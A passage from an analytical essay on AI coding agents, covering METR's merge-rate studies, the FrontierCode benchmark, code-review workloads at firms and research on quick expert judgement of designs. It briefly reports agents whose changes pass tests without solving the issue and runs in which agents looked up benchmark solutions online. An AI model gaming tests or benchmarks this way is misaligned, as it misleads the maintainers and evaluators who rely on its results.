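The maintainers sorted most rejections into three groups: the change didn't properly solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Only the third group is mainly about taste, and even it includes clear violations of the project's standards. Some of the gap therefore comes from bugs that the tests missed.

Maintainers accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without solving the issue. They accepted hardly any more from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality.

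The tests reveal little about design, and GPT-5 is the best example. METR found it substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, even though it passed the tests on nearly as many issues as Sonnet 4.5 (61 versus 63).

### Small changes and a single attempt

The human versions of these changes averaged about 17 lines. An agent can write clumsy code in a change that small but has little room to damage a program's architecture, so the study provides little evidence about the design of very large diffs.

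The agents also had only one attempt each. Human contributors usually revise their code after getting comments, and the 47 human pull requests were the versions that projects finally merged. METR says it isn't claiming that the agents lack ability, and it expects that better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. In SlopCodeBench, a paragraph of advice more than halved GPT-5.5's erosion, which fits that expectation. The newest model in METR's study, Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

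The reviews also differed somewhat from real ones, because the maintainers didn't have the automatic checks that projects normally run on each pull request. They may have recognised some of the human-written changes too. If that made them more lenient, the true baseline is below 68% and the adjusted gap is too wide.

### What the 68% figure says about taste

Maintainers asked for changes to almost a third of the human-written code that projects had already merged. This figure doesn't measure how often experts agree about taste.

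The two decisions took place under different conditions. A project's standards can rise over the years, and the original reviewer had the discussion and test results available. METR also resubmitted only changes that projects had accepted. To measure how often maintainers agree, researchers would also need to resubmit rejected changes and count how many a second maintainer accepts.

The progress estimates suggest that much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. Two maintainers can agree on which of two versions is simpler and still disagree about whether the better one is good enough, for example because only one of them insists on a clearer name.

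The agents' changes had problems beyond naming. METR repeated its comparison, counting a change as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The adjusted success rates were still about half the test scores. If the maintainers had mostly been objecting to names, the lower threshold should have closed most of the gap.

The 68% figure is a reason not to rely on one reviewer's decision to accept or reject a change. A reviewer who rejects an agent's change might well have rejected the same change from a colleague. Asking several maintainers to compare two versions of the same change would be a better test of taste, because the result wouldn't depend on how strict each maintainer is.

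### Eighteen larger tasks in 2025

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, used much larger changes, with the human versions averaging more than 500 lines. Its 18 tasks came from two mature projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis, and had taken their maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR staff reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed all the tests.

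Most of the faults in the four passing changes had little to do with design. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. Two had other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code, and one did not do the job properly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable, but it called such estimates very rough. A project could ask for tests, documentation and correct formatting in a few lines of instructions.

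One agent's code does contain the sort of check that programmers complain about. The task was to cut a piece out of a text without splitting emoji, some of which consist of several characters. The agent's function builds a list of the places where one visible character ends and another begins, and then does this:

```js
count = breaks.length + 1;
if (count === 0) {
    return '';
}
```

A list can't have a length of −1, so `count` is never 0 and the check never does anything. The function also checks the types of all three arguments, while the maintainer's version relies on the caller to pass the right types.

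As evidence about agents today, the study is history. It tested one old model with basic tools, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers.

### Whether merge rates are improving

In the March data, test scores rose faster than merge rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year. METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that led the field at their release. Of the three projects, Sphinx had test scores that rose much faster than merge rates, but for scikit-learn merge rates seem to have risen faster.

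Some readers of METR's chart argued that merge rates had not risen since early 2025. If one model is left out, a flat line fitted to the others predicts its merge rate slightly better than a sloping line does. Others objected that the chart mixes flagship models with cheaper ones and stops just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when many programmers noticed a sudden improvement.

Five models are too few to settle whether models are improving. With 95 issues, a merge rate of 25% has a margin of error of about nine points, so a real improvement of several points could easily go undetected. The merge rate can also stay flat while models improve, as it did when Opus 4's failures became less serious. A benchmark that has tested newer models provides better evidence.

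### A benchmark that asks about merging

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. The team works at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. The prompts are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark. Agents also get the project's guidelines on tests and style, but have to work out the rest of what the maintainer wants, as a new contributor would.

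FrontierCode grades a change in several ways:

| What it grades | How |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt if the agent chose different names |
| The agent's own tests | They have to fail on the original code |
| Build and style | The project's own commands have to succeed |
| Scope | Limits on which files the agent edits, how many lines it changes and where |
| Code quality | An LLM judge applies a criterion that the maintainer wrote |

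The second row catches tests that don't test anything. If an agent fixes a bug and adds a test for it, that test should fail on the code that still has the bug.

The scope limits target the over-editing that Zhu and colleagues measured, since an agent that rewrites half a file to fix one line would exceed them. They could also penalise an agent that fixes a real structural problem along the way. Many maintainers would accept that penalty, because they prefer to review a refactoring separately.

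Each criterion is either blocking or non-blocking. The maintainer would refuse to merge a change that fails a blocking criterion, for example because it has a bug or edits the wrong files. Non-blocking criteria cover qualities the maintainer would like but doesn't insist on, such as readability.

Rubrics like these can easily reject a good solution because it isn't the expected one, as happened to some refactorings in CodeTaste. To prevent this, each task's author has to write a valid solution that differs from the reference and check that it passes. The author also tries to get a good score with bad code, as a lazy programmer might.

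### Two ways to print a warning

One task concerns jsonschema, a command-line tool written in C++. The maintainer wants a single function, `LOG_WARNING`, to handle all the tool's warnings. It should add the prefix "warning:" and send the text to standard error, the channel on which programs report problems. Some warnings run over several lines. With the messages changed and shortened, this is how the maintainer wants them:

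```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Few people need to do it.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently did this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Few people need to do it.\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` writes to standard error, so both versions print the same text in the same place, and no test of the output could distinguish them. But the maintainer made the first form a blocking criterion, so Opus failed the task.

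The maintainer is thinking about later changes. Suppose the project decides to send its warnings to a log file. With the first version, a programmer edits `LOG_WARNING` and every warning goes to the file. With the second, only the opening line of each long warning goes to the file, and the rest still appears on the screen until somebody finds the code that prints it and changes that too. In Ousterhout's terms, Opus has created a dependency, because the code that prints a long warning now relies on where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text.

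Another maintainer might reasonably accept it. According to the task description, warnings always go to standard error, so Opus relied on something the project had promised. The log file may never be added, and if it is, an agent could probably find the stray lines in minutes. The task's wording is ambiguous. The first instruction is to encapsulate all warning logs, which favours the first version. A later instruction is to use the new function wherever the code prints "warning:" and a message, but the later lines of a long warning don't begin that way.

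In an ordinary review, the maintainer would leave a short comment and the agent would probably fix the code at once. On the benchmark, the agent fails the whole task because of this one choice, however good the rest of its work is.

### What a score of 13.4% means

Lu and colleagues report results for three sets of tasks: the 50 hardest (Diamond), the 100 hardest (Main) and all 150 (Extended). Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at launch in June 2026, scored 13.4% on Diamond. GPT-5.5 came second with 6.3%.

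It would be wrong to conclude that maintainers would have rejected 86.6% of Opus's changes. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores 0. A change that meets them all passes, and its score then depends on the weights of all the criteria it meets. Suppose an agent tries a task five times. Two attempts fail a blocking criterion, two pass but lose a fifth of the marks for readability, and one is perfect:

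average score = (0 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.52

Three of the five attempts (60%) were mergeable, but the score is 52%. The score can't exceed the pass rate, so Opus's score of 13.4% means it passed at least that often. If its passing changes earned 80% of the marks on average, it passed about 17% of the time.

The score also comes from tasks chosen for their difficulty, and the same model does much better on easier ones. Opus scored 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. Each set contains the harder one, so the set averages imply that Opus scored about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. These figures are approximate because Lu and colleagues report each model at its best-performing level of reasoning effort, which may differ between sets.

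### Newer models and harder tasks

Claude Fable 5 beat the 13.4% within a day, scoring 29.3% on the same hardest tasks, Cognition's Scott Wu announced in *A new top scorer just one day after our benchmark released*.

Cognition then revised the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 has only the Main and Extended sets and gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution online. On the version 1.1 Main set, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.5% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.3%. These scores and the jump on the Diamond set strongly suggest that mergeability has improved in 2026. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the original Main set and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1, but some of that rise may come from the revision.

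Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, has larger tasks than version 1.1. Its reference solutions edit 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. The tasks also have 43% more blocking criteria than those in the original June version.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
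| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The two leaders lost about ten points, and the others lost 19 to 27. Models that look almost equal on smaller tasks can therefore differ widely on larger ones. These results predate Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

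Version 2.0 also puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. If the prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, the agent should fix both. An agent now has to avoid doing too much or too little without being told how much to change. Maintainers expect this judgment from experienced colleagues, and Thillen and colleagues found something close to it missing when agents got only a vague request.

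The benchmark's standard may be higher than the one projects apply to people. In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition's checks often found edge cases that the original solutions had missed, and an agent once found a security hole in a project's own version. Lu and colleagues gave no score for human contributors when they launched the benchmark, but people would probably score well below 100% too, since METR's maintainers asked for changes to a third of merged human code.

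### Cognition's interest in the results

Cognition has a commercial interest in these scores. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes the company's own coding model by first citing its FrontierCode score, which was within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's at a much lower cost. Cognition also keeps the tasks private, with good reason, since AI companies could otherwise train on the answers. But this means outsiders can't read the rubrics and judge whether each blocking criterion should be blocking. Epoch AI's page provides no independent check, because it takes its figures from Cognition's leaderboard.

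Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode makes far fewer grading mistakes than other benchmarks, but this claim is also hard to check. They report the same 81% reduction for wrongly accepted solutions compared with SWE-Bench Pro and for all grading mistakes compared with other leading benchmarks.

The scores don't look rigged in Cognition's favour. Cognition published both results, even though SWE-2 fell from third of the eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0. The fall doesn't suggest that Cognition trained SWE-2 specifically for the older tasks, because SWE-2 beat Kimi K3, the model it was further trained from, by about six points on both versions.

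When Cognition chooses models for its own product, it has the engineers with the best taste use each new model for a real day's work, then asks whether they would keep the code. It doesn't rely on benchmarks. Silas Alberti, who helped create FrontierCode, says "we trust no eval" in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*.

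## Why large diffs outrun line-by-line review

The human-written changes in METR's March study averaged about 17 lines. At 400 lines an hour, a maintainer can read that in two or three minutes, but a 10,000-line diff takes 25 hours. Few projects have anyone who can spend three working days on one pull request, and most people who tried would start skimming long before the end.

### How fast people read code

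Such speeds usually come from a study that the software company SmartBear finished at Cisco in 2006. For ten months, 50 developers of a teleconferencing product reviewed every change before checking it in, and SmartBear collected data on 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines. SmartBear wrote the account in CM Crossroads itself. Because it sells the review tool that the developers used, it had an interest in showing that review works, but less reason to show that review is slow.

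Reviewing speeds varied widely, but reviewers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less and found about 15 defects an hour, according to Dr. Dobb's. According to the study's conclusions, reposted on Cacher, anything under 500 lines an hour is still good, and a review should cover at most 400 lines at a time, preferably under 200. A session should last no more than 60 to 90 minutes, because people find far fewer defects after that.

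| Lines in the diff | At 300 lines an hour | At 400 lines an hour | 90-minute sessions at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 minutes | 9 minutes | 1 |
| 400 | 1 h 20 min | 1 h | 1 |
| 2,000 | 6 h 40 min | 5 h | 4 |
| 10,000 | 33 h 20 min | 25 h | 17 |

Cisco's developers don't seem to have kept to these limits. SmartBear's totals work out to an average of 1,280 lines per review, although a few very large reviews could account for much of that.

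The figures are also 20 years old and describe code that people wrote. A reader may get through an agent's repetitive code faster, but will lose time on its needless checks.

### What reviewers find

In a critique of the Cisco study, Conley noticed two results that seem to conflict. Reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes, but a roughly constant number per hour. Both can be true if reviewers don't spend proportionally longer on larger changes. Suppose one reviewer spends an hour on 200 lines and another spends an hour on 2,000, and each finds 15 defects. The first has found 75 per thousand lines and the second 7.5. The second reviewer reads just as well, and might have found many more defects in ten hours.

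Defects found per line is also a weak measure of what reviewers miss, because nobody knows how many defects the code contained. Large changes may simply contain fewer defects per line.

Fregnan and colleagues (2022) found that reviewers give less attention to files shown late in a review than to files shown early. Review tools commonly sort files by name, so the file with the most important design decision may come last.

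Most of the problems that careful reviewers find have little to do with whether the program works. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 defects from nine industrial and 23 student reviews. Three quarters did not affect the software's visible behavior, and fixing them made the code easier to understand and change. This category is broader than design, since it also includes problems such as unclear names. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that reviews at Microsoft were less about defects than developers expected, and that they also spread knowledge and produced alternative solutions. A team that stopped reading closely would therefore lose mostly benefits whose absence customers would not notice for some time.

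### More changes, and somewhat larger ones

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines in the average human-merged diff at Meta rose by 105.9% in a year, while diffs per developer rose by 51%. Together, these figures imply about 3.1 times as much code per developer, if both cover roughly the same diffs. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase to agents. Over the same period, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. The researchers all worked on the system Meta built to relieve this backlog, so they had a reason to emphasize the backlog, but the counts come directly from Meta's records.

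The typical pull request is still small. DX, which sells software for measuring developers' work, reports in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* that the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026. A reviewer can read 72 lines in 11 minutes. Most diffs are therefore short enough to read line by line, and for most teams the difficulty is the number of diffs.

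Very large diffs are a separate and common problem. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The median respondent reviewed code for 6 to 10 hours a week, enough for 2,400 to 4,000 lines at 400 lines an hour. At that pace, a single 10,000-line diff would take roughly two and a half to four weeks. Of the respondents, 47% said the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time, and 60% said this happened more often than before AI tools, while 13% said it happened less often.

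### Longer reviews at 655 firms

A team that gets more code than it can read may let the work wait. The economists Chen and Stratton (2026) found this pattern in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records from Jellyfish, a company that tracks engineering teams' activity. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so they could compare the changes at firms that had adopted agents with those at firms that had not yet done so.

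Their August version covered 718 firms up to March 2026. Reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. The November version extends the data to August 2026 and covers 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main estimates:

| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
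|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |

Larger diffs can't explain much of this. If lines rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, the average pull request grew by only about 6%, yet reviewers spent 58.5% longer on it. The August estimates, 30% more lines and 23% more pull requests, imply almost the same growth. Chen and Stratton's explanation is that AI can lower the quality of the code reviewers receive as well as raise the quantity. Some firms may also have tightened their rules. One engineer told the researchers that their company had started to require senior approval for AI-generated code after it caused outages.

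New reviewers would help less than existing ones. People already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, and a firm can't quickly hire someone who knows why its billing system is built the way it is. Chen and Stratton estimate that the firms did shift labour towards review, with reviewing up 43.4% and coding down 22.7%.

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Two days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams approve the extra code without really reading it. He withdrew the claim after seeing these results, but still suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

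In the public projects covered by *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones. The difference was statistically significant only for Copilot and Codex, and it was small for both. Developers may give those two agents simpler tasks, which would make the changes quicker to approve.

### Less reading at one company

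Teams can also keep up by reading less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company put no limit on spending for AI tools.

It reached the goal in the tenth month. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, partly because more developers were active, while the number of people reviewing rose to only 1.5 times. Review changed a good deal:

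| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since good code may need no comment. But better code probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because reviewers were also running out of time.

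The reviews that did happen took longer. He et al. compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal was set, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and drew about 9% more comments. Reviewers at this company, like those at Chen and Stratton's firms, were slower with agents' code, but they reviewed a smaller share of it.

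People at AI developers may also be reading less of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source repositories of 224 organisations. People formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of it. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

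The lack of close reading doesn't appear to have caused serious problems at He's company. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and in the week or two after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is one company with unusually good conditions, so its results may not hold elsewhere, but they are evidence against the claim that unread code soon breaks.

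### What reverts miss

As in Kraishan's study, reverts mostly undo changes that broke something, so a sharp rise in such failures would probably have shown up in the reverts. Although He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, they say they can't rule out problems that develop more slowly.

The share of changes that are reverted can also hold steady or fall while the number of reverts grows. By April 2026, AI use had raised the number of pull requests per developer to an estimated 1.8 times what it would have been, and the number of reverts to 1.4 times, so reverts made up a smaller share of a larger total. Bug fixes grew faster still, to 2.6 times, but He and colleagues can't tell how many of them repaired old faults and how many repaired new ones.

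Serious design faults are especially unlikely to be reverted. At the shop that stored its delivery dates as text, nobody has a reason to undo the change while that is still easy, and a year later the team has to write a conversion instead. That conversion is another merged pull request, so at a company that measures productivity by merged pull requests, repairing the bad design looks like extra productivity.

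The age of the code also matters. At He's company, AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Much of the extra code therefore went into young projects, where fewer people have yet had to build on earlier choices.

Mäntylä and Lassenius's result suggests that if reviewers read less, most of what they miss would probably never have led to a revert. He and colleagues would have seen flat reverts whether the design had stayed as good as before or had been slowly getting worse. The same is true of the steady bug reports at Chen and Stratton's firms. Better evidence would come from measuring whether later changes take longer in code that people hadn't read closely than in code they had.

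Revert rates also depend on how the changes were selected. Meta lets some low-risk diffs through without human review, and its teams revert these a third as often as other diffs. But the system picks these diffs because they look safe, so they should be reverted less often whether or not a human reviews them. Its AI reviewer also treats added defensive code as a sign of safety. That makes sense for preventing outages, but it means a needless fallback like those Ronacher complains about would count in a diff's favour.

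### What reviewers do with the time they have

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% of developers said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI tools arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. When asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. The researchers also interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads. One said they had been asked to stay in full control of the code, but then "a switch flipped" and they lost the patience to read it line by line.

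Reviewers used to save time by reading code less closely when it came from a colleague whose code normally worked. Several interviewees said they can no longer do this when they can't tell how much of a change its author has read, and one now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's. Among respondents, 49% said authors are more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said this happens less often. Written descriptions have improved, with 47% saying they less often lack the necessary context, but an agent can write a good summary of a change that its author doesn't understand.

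Under this pressure, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed the shift because AI tools now catch many of the small faults that used to take up their time. Others used it to cope with the volume. The figures are self-reported by 322 people at one company, where only 9% of the developers invited took part in the survey, and they don't measure how well reviewers judge designs.

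AI review doesn't seem to have solved the problem of volume. Respondents who used AI to review code found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't, and more frequent use was not linked to less difficulty. The most likely reason is that overloaded people turn to these tools first, since 68% of respondents said AI had made their reviews faster and 78% said it had made them better. Even with faster reviews, the queue can keep growing if the amount of new code increases more quickly than review speed.

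Reviewers also get involved in design later than they used to. More respondents agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss design with them less before submitting a pull request. Interviewees explained that an agent makes it easy to build a design and see how it turns out. A reviewer who would once have objected to a sketch may therefore first see the design as a finished diff.

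## Judging a design at a glance

A reviewer who first sees a design as a finished 5,000-line diff can read only a small part of it closely and has to judge the rest by its shape. Premise 4 of the argument is that skilled readers can judge a design this way. Psychologists have studied quick expert judgement for decades, mostly outside programming, and their results support the premise only under certain conditions.

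### Five seconds at a chessboard

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tested a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner. The players looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. In middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

Chase and Simon also scattered pieces at random over the board. There the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, so the master's advantage didn't come from a better general memory. Chase and Simon proposed that a master recognises familiar groups of pieces, which they call chunks. Someone with room for about five chunks in short-term memory can remember 20 pieces or more if each chunk contains four or five.

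Three players is a very small sample, and Simon later revised part of the result. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996), Gobet and Simon concluded that stronger players remember random boards better too.

Remembering a position is also different from judging it. Earlier research by Adriaan de Groot connects the two. He found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players but start with better ones. They quickly see a promising move and then check it. Chase and Simon's master had trouble with positions that looked "unreasonable" to him or came from the middle of an exchange of pieces.

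### Plans and broken conventions

Programmers have something like chunks. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts know standard code fragments for common jobs, called "programming plans", and conventions for combining them. One convention is that a variable's name should reflect what it does.

Détienne, in *Expert Programming Knowledge*, describes how they tested this. Programmers saw a program with one line missing and filled in whatever seemed to fit best, without knowing what the program was for. Some versions followed the conventions and others broke them. An invented example shows the difference:

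```python
longest = 0
for days in delivery_times:
    if days ____ longest:
        longest = days
```

Most programmers would write `>` in the gap. Now suppose the first line is `longest = 1000000`. The program only makes sense if it looks for the shortest time, so the missing symbol is `<` and the variable has a misleading name. A programmer who relies on the variable's name still writes `>`.

Experts did better than novices overall, but broken conventions hurt the experts more, because they tended to fill in the conventional line even where it was wrong. Détienne also cites an experiment much like the one with random chessboards. Experts remembered programs better than novices only when the lines were in a sensible order.

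An expert who reads quickly partly sees what they expect the code to contain. This makes conventional code fast to read, but also makes one wrong symbol in a familiar pattern easy to miss.

### The first scan

Eye trackers show that reviewers usually look over the whole program before they study any of it. In *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (2006), Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues gave five students six short C programs with one fault each. The students looked at 72.8% of the lines in the first 30% of their review time. Those who cut this scan short tended to take longer to find the fault.

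*Analyzing and Interpreting Eye Movements in C++* (Hauser, Grabinger and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar change from scanning to close inspection in 34 people, and the more experienced ones found more errors. But the programs in both studies fitted on one screen, whereas a reviewer of a 5,000-line diff has to build up the overview from a list of files and a lot of scrolling.

Hauser and colleagues took their model from radiology, where researchers have measured what experts can judge at a glance. According to *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, radiologists can tell normal from abnormal mammograms better than chance after half a second. Untrained people do no better than chance even with unlimited time.

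Judgments from a single glance are still noisy. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists judged the same images on two occasions after seeing each for half a second. Only 13 were consistent enough between the two occasions to meet the usual minimum standard, and agreement between radiologists was poor.

### When quick judgement deserves trust

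The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how experts' intuitions fail, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose intuitions worked. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. What the expert sees must be reliably related to what happens later, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead don't.

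Reviewers of AI-written code partly meet the first condition. If a diff contains the same block seven times, whoever changes one copy will have to find the other six, which is about as regular as anything in programming. Whether a data structure will suit next year's features is less predictable, closer to a political forecast. Simple measures of structure predict this poorly, as erosion did in SlopCodeBench. Experts may notice things these measures miss, but this still needs to be shown.

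The signs also vary by model. Luo and colleagues found large differences in needless precautions even between Claude models, so the signs a reviewer learns from one model may not apply to the next.

The bigger problem is that reviewers get poor feedback on their design judgments. A crash may show up within a day, but a decision to store dates as text may cause no trouble for a year, and by then the reviewer may have forgotten approving it. Reviewers also never see how the designs they rejected would have turned out.

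Feedback can even mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who predicted which patients would develop typhoid, then checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands. The predictions came true because the physician was infecting the patients. A milder version can happen in code review when a reviewer rejects a design, the author rewrites it and the new version works well. The reviewer takes this as proof of good judgement, although the first version might have worked just as well.

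Maintainers who have spent ten years on one project probably come closest to meeting both conditions, since they have had to deal with the consequences of their own approvals. Even they may be good at some parts of the job and poor at others, which Kahneman and Klein consider normal for professionals.

A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgement is right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports a study in which 86 programmers judged whether generated assertions about a piece of code were correct. They accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally confident in both cases. Poor explanations made them less accurate and more confident.

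### Ten minutes with 5,000 lines

Suppose the online shop wants customers to be able to move a delivery to another day. It uses seven delivery companies. An agent submits a diff with this summary:

```
94 files changed, 4610 insertions(+), 390 deletions(-)
```

The reviewer starts with the net growth of 4,220 lines. The feature needs a page, a rule about which days are available, and a message to the warehouse, so several hundred lines would have been unsurprising. Tests account for 1,900 of the new lines, but that still leaves far too many.

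The reviewer next looks at the list of changed files. The order page and the delivery code belong there, but the list also includes the tax report, the gift cards and the login page. When a small feature requires changes in so many places, many parts of the program often depend on a detail that only one part should handle.

The reviewer then looks at the new types and interfaces, reading names and parameters but skipping the code inside. Three new classes, `DeliveryChange`, `ChangeRequest` and `RescheduleData`, all hold an order number, an old date and a new date. One function looks like this:

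```python
def earliest_date(order, is_gift, is_reschedule, from_report):
```

The last parameter identifies which part of the program is calling the function, so anyone who changes the function has to think about its callers. Ousterhout calls this a dependency.

Scrolling quickly through the rest, the reviewer notices the same outline again and again, a staircase of seven branches:

```python
if carrier == "red":
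    earliest = order.ship_date + timedelta(days=2)
elif carrier == "blue":
    earliest = order.ship_date + timedelta(days=3)
```

A search finds the staircase in 14 files. Only two of them have a special case that adds a day for gifts, so at least some of the files are probably wrong.

Klein found that fire commanders usually think of one plan and run it through in their heads before acting. The reviewer can do the same with a likely future change. If the shop signs up an eighth delivery company, somebody will have to edit 14 files. The fault is that the program keeps each company's delivery time in its code when it could keep it in the database. One comment can ask for that, and the staircases then shrink to a single line in one place:

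```python
earliest = order.ship_date + order.carrier.transit_time
```

The reviewer has read perhaps 200 lines. The agent tries again and comes back with a diff of 700.

Any of these signs can appear in a well-designed change. Renaming a widely used function can change hundreds of files, a generated file can add thousands of lines, and Hugging Face's transformers library repeats code on purpose. Reviewers should use the quick look to decide where to read closely, and judge the design only after doing so.

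### What the quick look misses

The new version has a tidy outline, but it could still contain serious faults. Customers may change the date up to and including two days before delivery, but the agent wrote `>` where it needed `>=`. The page takes the order number from the web address and never checks who owns the order, so anyone can reschedule a stranger's delivery by editing the number. The code doesn't send the warehouse the new date, so the parcel leaves on the old one.

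The wrong symbol is hard to see because it sits in a familiar pattern. The missing ownership check and warehouse message are even harder to see, because the shape of a diff shows only what the agent wrote. To notice that they are missing, the reviewer has to know beforehand what the change needs.

Duplication can also be invisible if the original is in a file the diff doesn't touch. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found nearly twice as much redundancy in agents' pull requests as in people's, yet reviewers' comments on the agents' work were more often neutral or positive. The tone of those comments doesn't prove that reviewers missed the duplication.

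A quick look at a diff is much more useful for finding reasons to reject it than reasons to accept it. A plainly overcomplicated structure is enough to send the work back, but a tidy outline doesn't show that the code works, for example that the warehouse gets its message.

### Why simple designs are easier to review

Taste has made the diff short enough for someone to read. At 400 lines an hour, the first version would take twelve and a half hours, and nobody would read it. The second would take an hour and 45 minutes.

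Good structure also lets the reviewer skip more of what remains. If the rest of the shop calls the delivery code through one function with clearly specified behavior, the reviewer can check the specification and its tests first and leave the implementation for later. If the function behaves differently for different callers, the reviewer has to read the callers too. And if a change makes the same replacement in 90 files, the reviewer can read three and have a program confirm that the others match.

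Poorly designed diffs are thus longer, and a reviewer can safely skip less of them. They may also lack the familiar patterns that let experts review quickly. This is a serious problem for the argument in the five premises, because quick review works best on the diffs that need it least. However, a reviewer can treat the difficulty of understanding a diff as a finding. An expert who can't make sense of a change after ten minutes has a good reason to send it back, even if every line is correct.

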